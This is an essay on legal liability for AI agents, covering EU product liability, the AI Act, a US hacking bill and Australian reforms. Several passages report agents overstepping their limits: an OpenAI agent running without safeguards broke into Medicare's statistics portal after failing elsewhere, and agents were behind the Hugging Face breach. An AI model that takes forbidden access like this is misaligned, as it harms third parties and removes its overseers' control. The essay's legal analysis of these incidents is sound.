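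A developer can't plead that its model acted by itself, but it can plead that no reasonable developer would have foreseen what the model did, which could bring back much of the barred argument. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its bill analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that autonomous systems can behave in ways neither developers nor deployers can foresee, and that courts may therefore struggle to apply the usual rules.

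Much will depend on how specifically courts define what someone should have foreseen. Nobody could have predicted the missing reference number, but the firm knew that some of the agent's work would be wrong. Courts should ask whether errors in general were foreseeable, and if they do, the remaining defence will rarely help a firm that skipped an obvious test.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

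The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product however a company supplies it, including as an online service, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Liability is strict, so the claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

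The double-charged customers can't use the product liability directive, because it doesn't cover money that someone has overpaid. The German justice ministry, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI*, describes product liability as covering injury and damage to other property, not a product that merely works badly. The directive does cover the destruction of data that people don't use professionally. If the shop printed customers' photographs on mugs and the agent deleted the originals because of a defect, a customer could claim the recovery costs from the AI system's provider.

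She would also find it easier to prove her claim than under older rules. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that once she has made her claim plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. The court can presume that the product was defective if the defendant refuses, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects caused by updates they control. They keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict it.

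Each state has to write the directive into its own law, and many are late. At the start of November, Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, while 12 states were under way and 13 had made no significant progress. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that the German government published its act on 27 October, so the count seems to predate that act. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), although the responsible department had indicated that it would meet the deadline. In a late state, a claimant generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, so courts there will apply the old national rules and interpret them in light of the directive where they can.

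The national versions will also differ. German courts can order third parties, such as software providers, to disclose evidence, which could help a claimant whose best evidence is on a model developer's servers. But the courts cannot presume a defect if a third party refuses, and third parties can protect their trade secrets.

The start date of the EU's new product liability rules matters less for agents than for most products, because developers update agents so often. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* notes that a substantial modification or update after 9 December may bring an older product under the new rules. In Britain, the Law Commission has also proposed treating software as a product, but its consultation runs until January 2027.

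### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission withdrew its planned separate directive on AI liability in 2025, and the EU now relies mainly on the AI Act, which aims to prevent harm (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by stopping them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the systems' logs.

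An amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

An agent that upgrades a payment library almost certainly isn't high-risk, but one that ranks the firm's job applicants would be. Neither article entitles a victim to compensation, which is a matter for national law. However, a firm that ignored Article 26 would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care.

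### The American bill on hacking by agents

American hacking law has a more obvious gap than consumer law does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can sue. Dickinson Wright points out that intent is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

Plaintiffs are already trying other legal routes. After the Hugging Face breach and similar incidents, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws. Florida's attorney general sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

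On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that it would cover operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be civilly and criminally liable if they had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't apply to a double charge.

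The bill had not become law by November, and its prospects are uncertain. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation. A Senate hearing the day before the announcement ended without agreement on next steps (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A week later, a House Democrat circulated a broader draft that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

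### Who answered for the Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI was using an unreleased agent of its own to research medical spending, so there was no customer to share the blame. The agent was running without the usual safeguards. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records.

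That was on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing past runs, but the company waited until 10 September to notify the government. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed the message the next afternoon. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and called the company's response "not good enough". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman had declined to appear. Kwon said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have been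 discovered without OpenAI's email. Medicare's operator couldn't have made a claim over a breach it didn't know about, whereas the shop's customers can see a double charge on their bank statements.

OpenAI explained what had happened and changed its procedures, but it isn't expected to face any legal penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police said more narrowly that they weren't investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

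On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. It plans to make incident reports mandatory and to create a regulator that can impose large penalties, and it will put an AI bill to parliament in 2027. It is also considering a crime of "failure to prevent". A company would commit this crime if it developed a model that engages in harmful activity and had not taken reasonable measures to prevent the harm, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant the agent to break in. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and conceded that for now they decide for themselves whether to report, as ČT24 notes in *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

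### Strict liability

Some reformers want AI companies to be strictly liable, which means paying for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Victims would no longer have to prove carelessness in the training of a model that nobody fully understands. Strict liability would influence how much companies use agents, as well as how carefully they use them. Suppose that even with every sensible test, each release by an agent leaves customers with €30 of expected losses and saves the firm €20. A careful firm would not be liable under a negligence rule, so it would keep the €20 while its customers bore the €30. Under strict liability the firm would have to cover the €30 itself, so it would stop using the agent for releases.

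In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley describes a much weaker rule than these reformers want, one that holds companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly. He is still sometimes counted among the reformers because he wants the law to treat agents as products.

The usual objection is cost. At a hearing on Germany's new law, a representative of the country's chambers of industry and commerce argued that the draft went further than the EU required and protected trade secrets too little, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). He warned that this could make products more expensive and damage Germany's economy. The consumer federation thought the draft required too little disclosure, and proposed a compensation fund if later incidents showed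 that victims needed one.

A better objection is that strict liability may fall on a company that can't control the risk. A developer doesn't know whether the shop tested slow payments. If it had to pay for the harm whenever a customer skipped a test, it would raise its prices for careful firms too. The EU directive avoids this by imposing liability only for defective products. Courts then have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect an agent to be, which brings back some of the argument about reasonable care.

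### The law of dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard draw on medieval English law, which treated animals according to how dangerous they were and whether anyone owned them. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their four categories. A low-risk system with an owner, such as New York City's chatbot for businesses, is a Pomeranian, and its owner pays for its mistakes. A high-risk system with an owner, such as one that prioritises emergency patients, is a pit bull and needs closer regulation. An open model that thousands of people have copied and modified is a fox, which the law mostly tolerates. A dangerous system outside anyone's control is a wolf, which medieval communities hunted down.

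The analogy with animals is useful because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether an agent has intentions. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even though the dog chose to bite. The analogy also allows for different rules depending on how dangerous an agent is.

But an agent's danger depends more on its access than on its breed. The shop's agent is like a Pomeranian while it works in a copy of the code, and more like a pit bull once someone gives it the live key. Its ownership is also unclear, because the firm runs the agent but another company trains the model and can change it overnight. Farrar compares the wolf category with the Hugging Face breach, but investigators traced those agents to OpenAI, which could pay. For a true wolf, an agent with no traceable owner, the analogy suggests how to stop the harm but not who should compensate the victims.

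### Legal personhood for agents

Burgess suggests that the law might come to treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors and eventually as responsible individuals. He thinks this could become practical when many people's software has contributed to a decision and nobody can trace the decision to any one of them. The law already allows companies, which aren't human beings either, to own property, sign contracts and be sued. If an agent had the same status, a victim would at least know whom to sue.

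A victim who sues the agent itself might win and collect very little. If a firm registered its agent as a legal person with €5,000 and the agent caused €200,000 of damage, the victim would be left €195,000 short unless the law also allowed a claim against the firm. Companies raise the same problem, but they usually have a business to protect and directors whom a court can punish.

Lawmakers could require every agent to carry enough insurance to compensate its victims. But the insurer would be the one paying, and the law could get the same result by requiring the firm to buy insurance. Legal personhood would help mainly where no firm can be found, and an agent that nobody admits to running is also the least likely to be insured.
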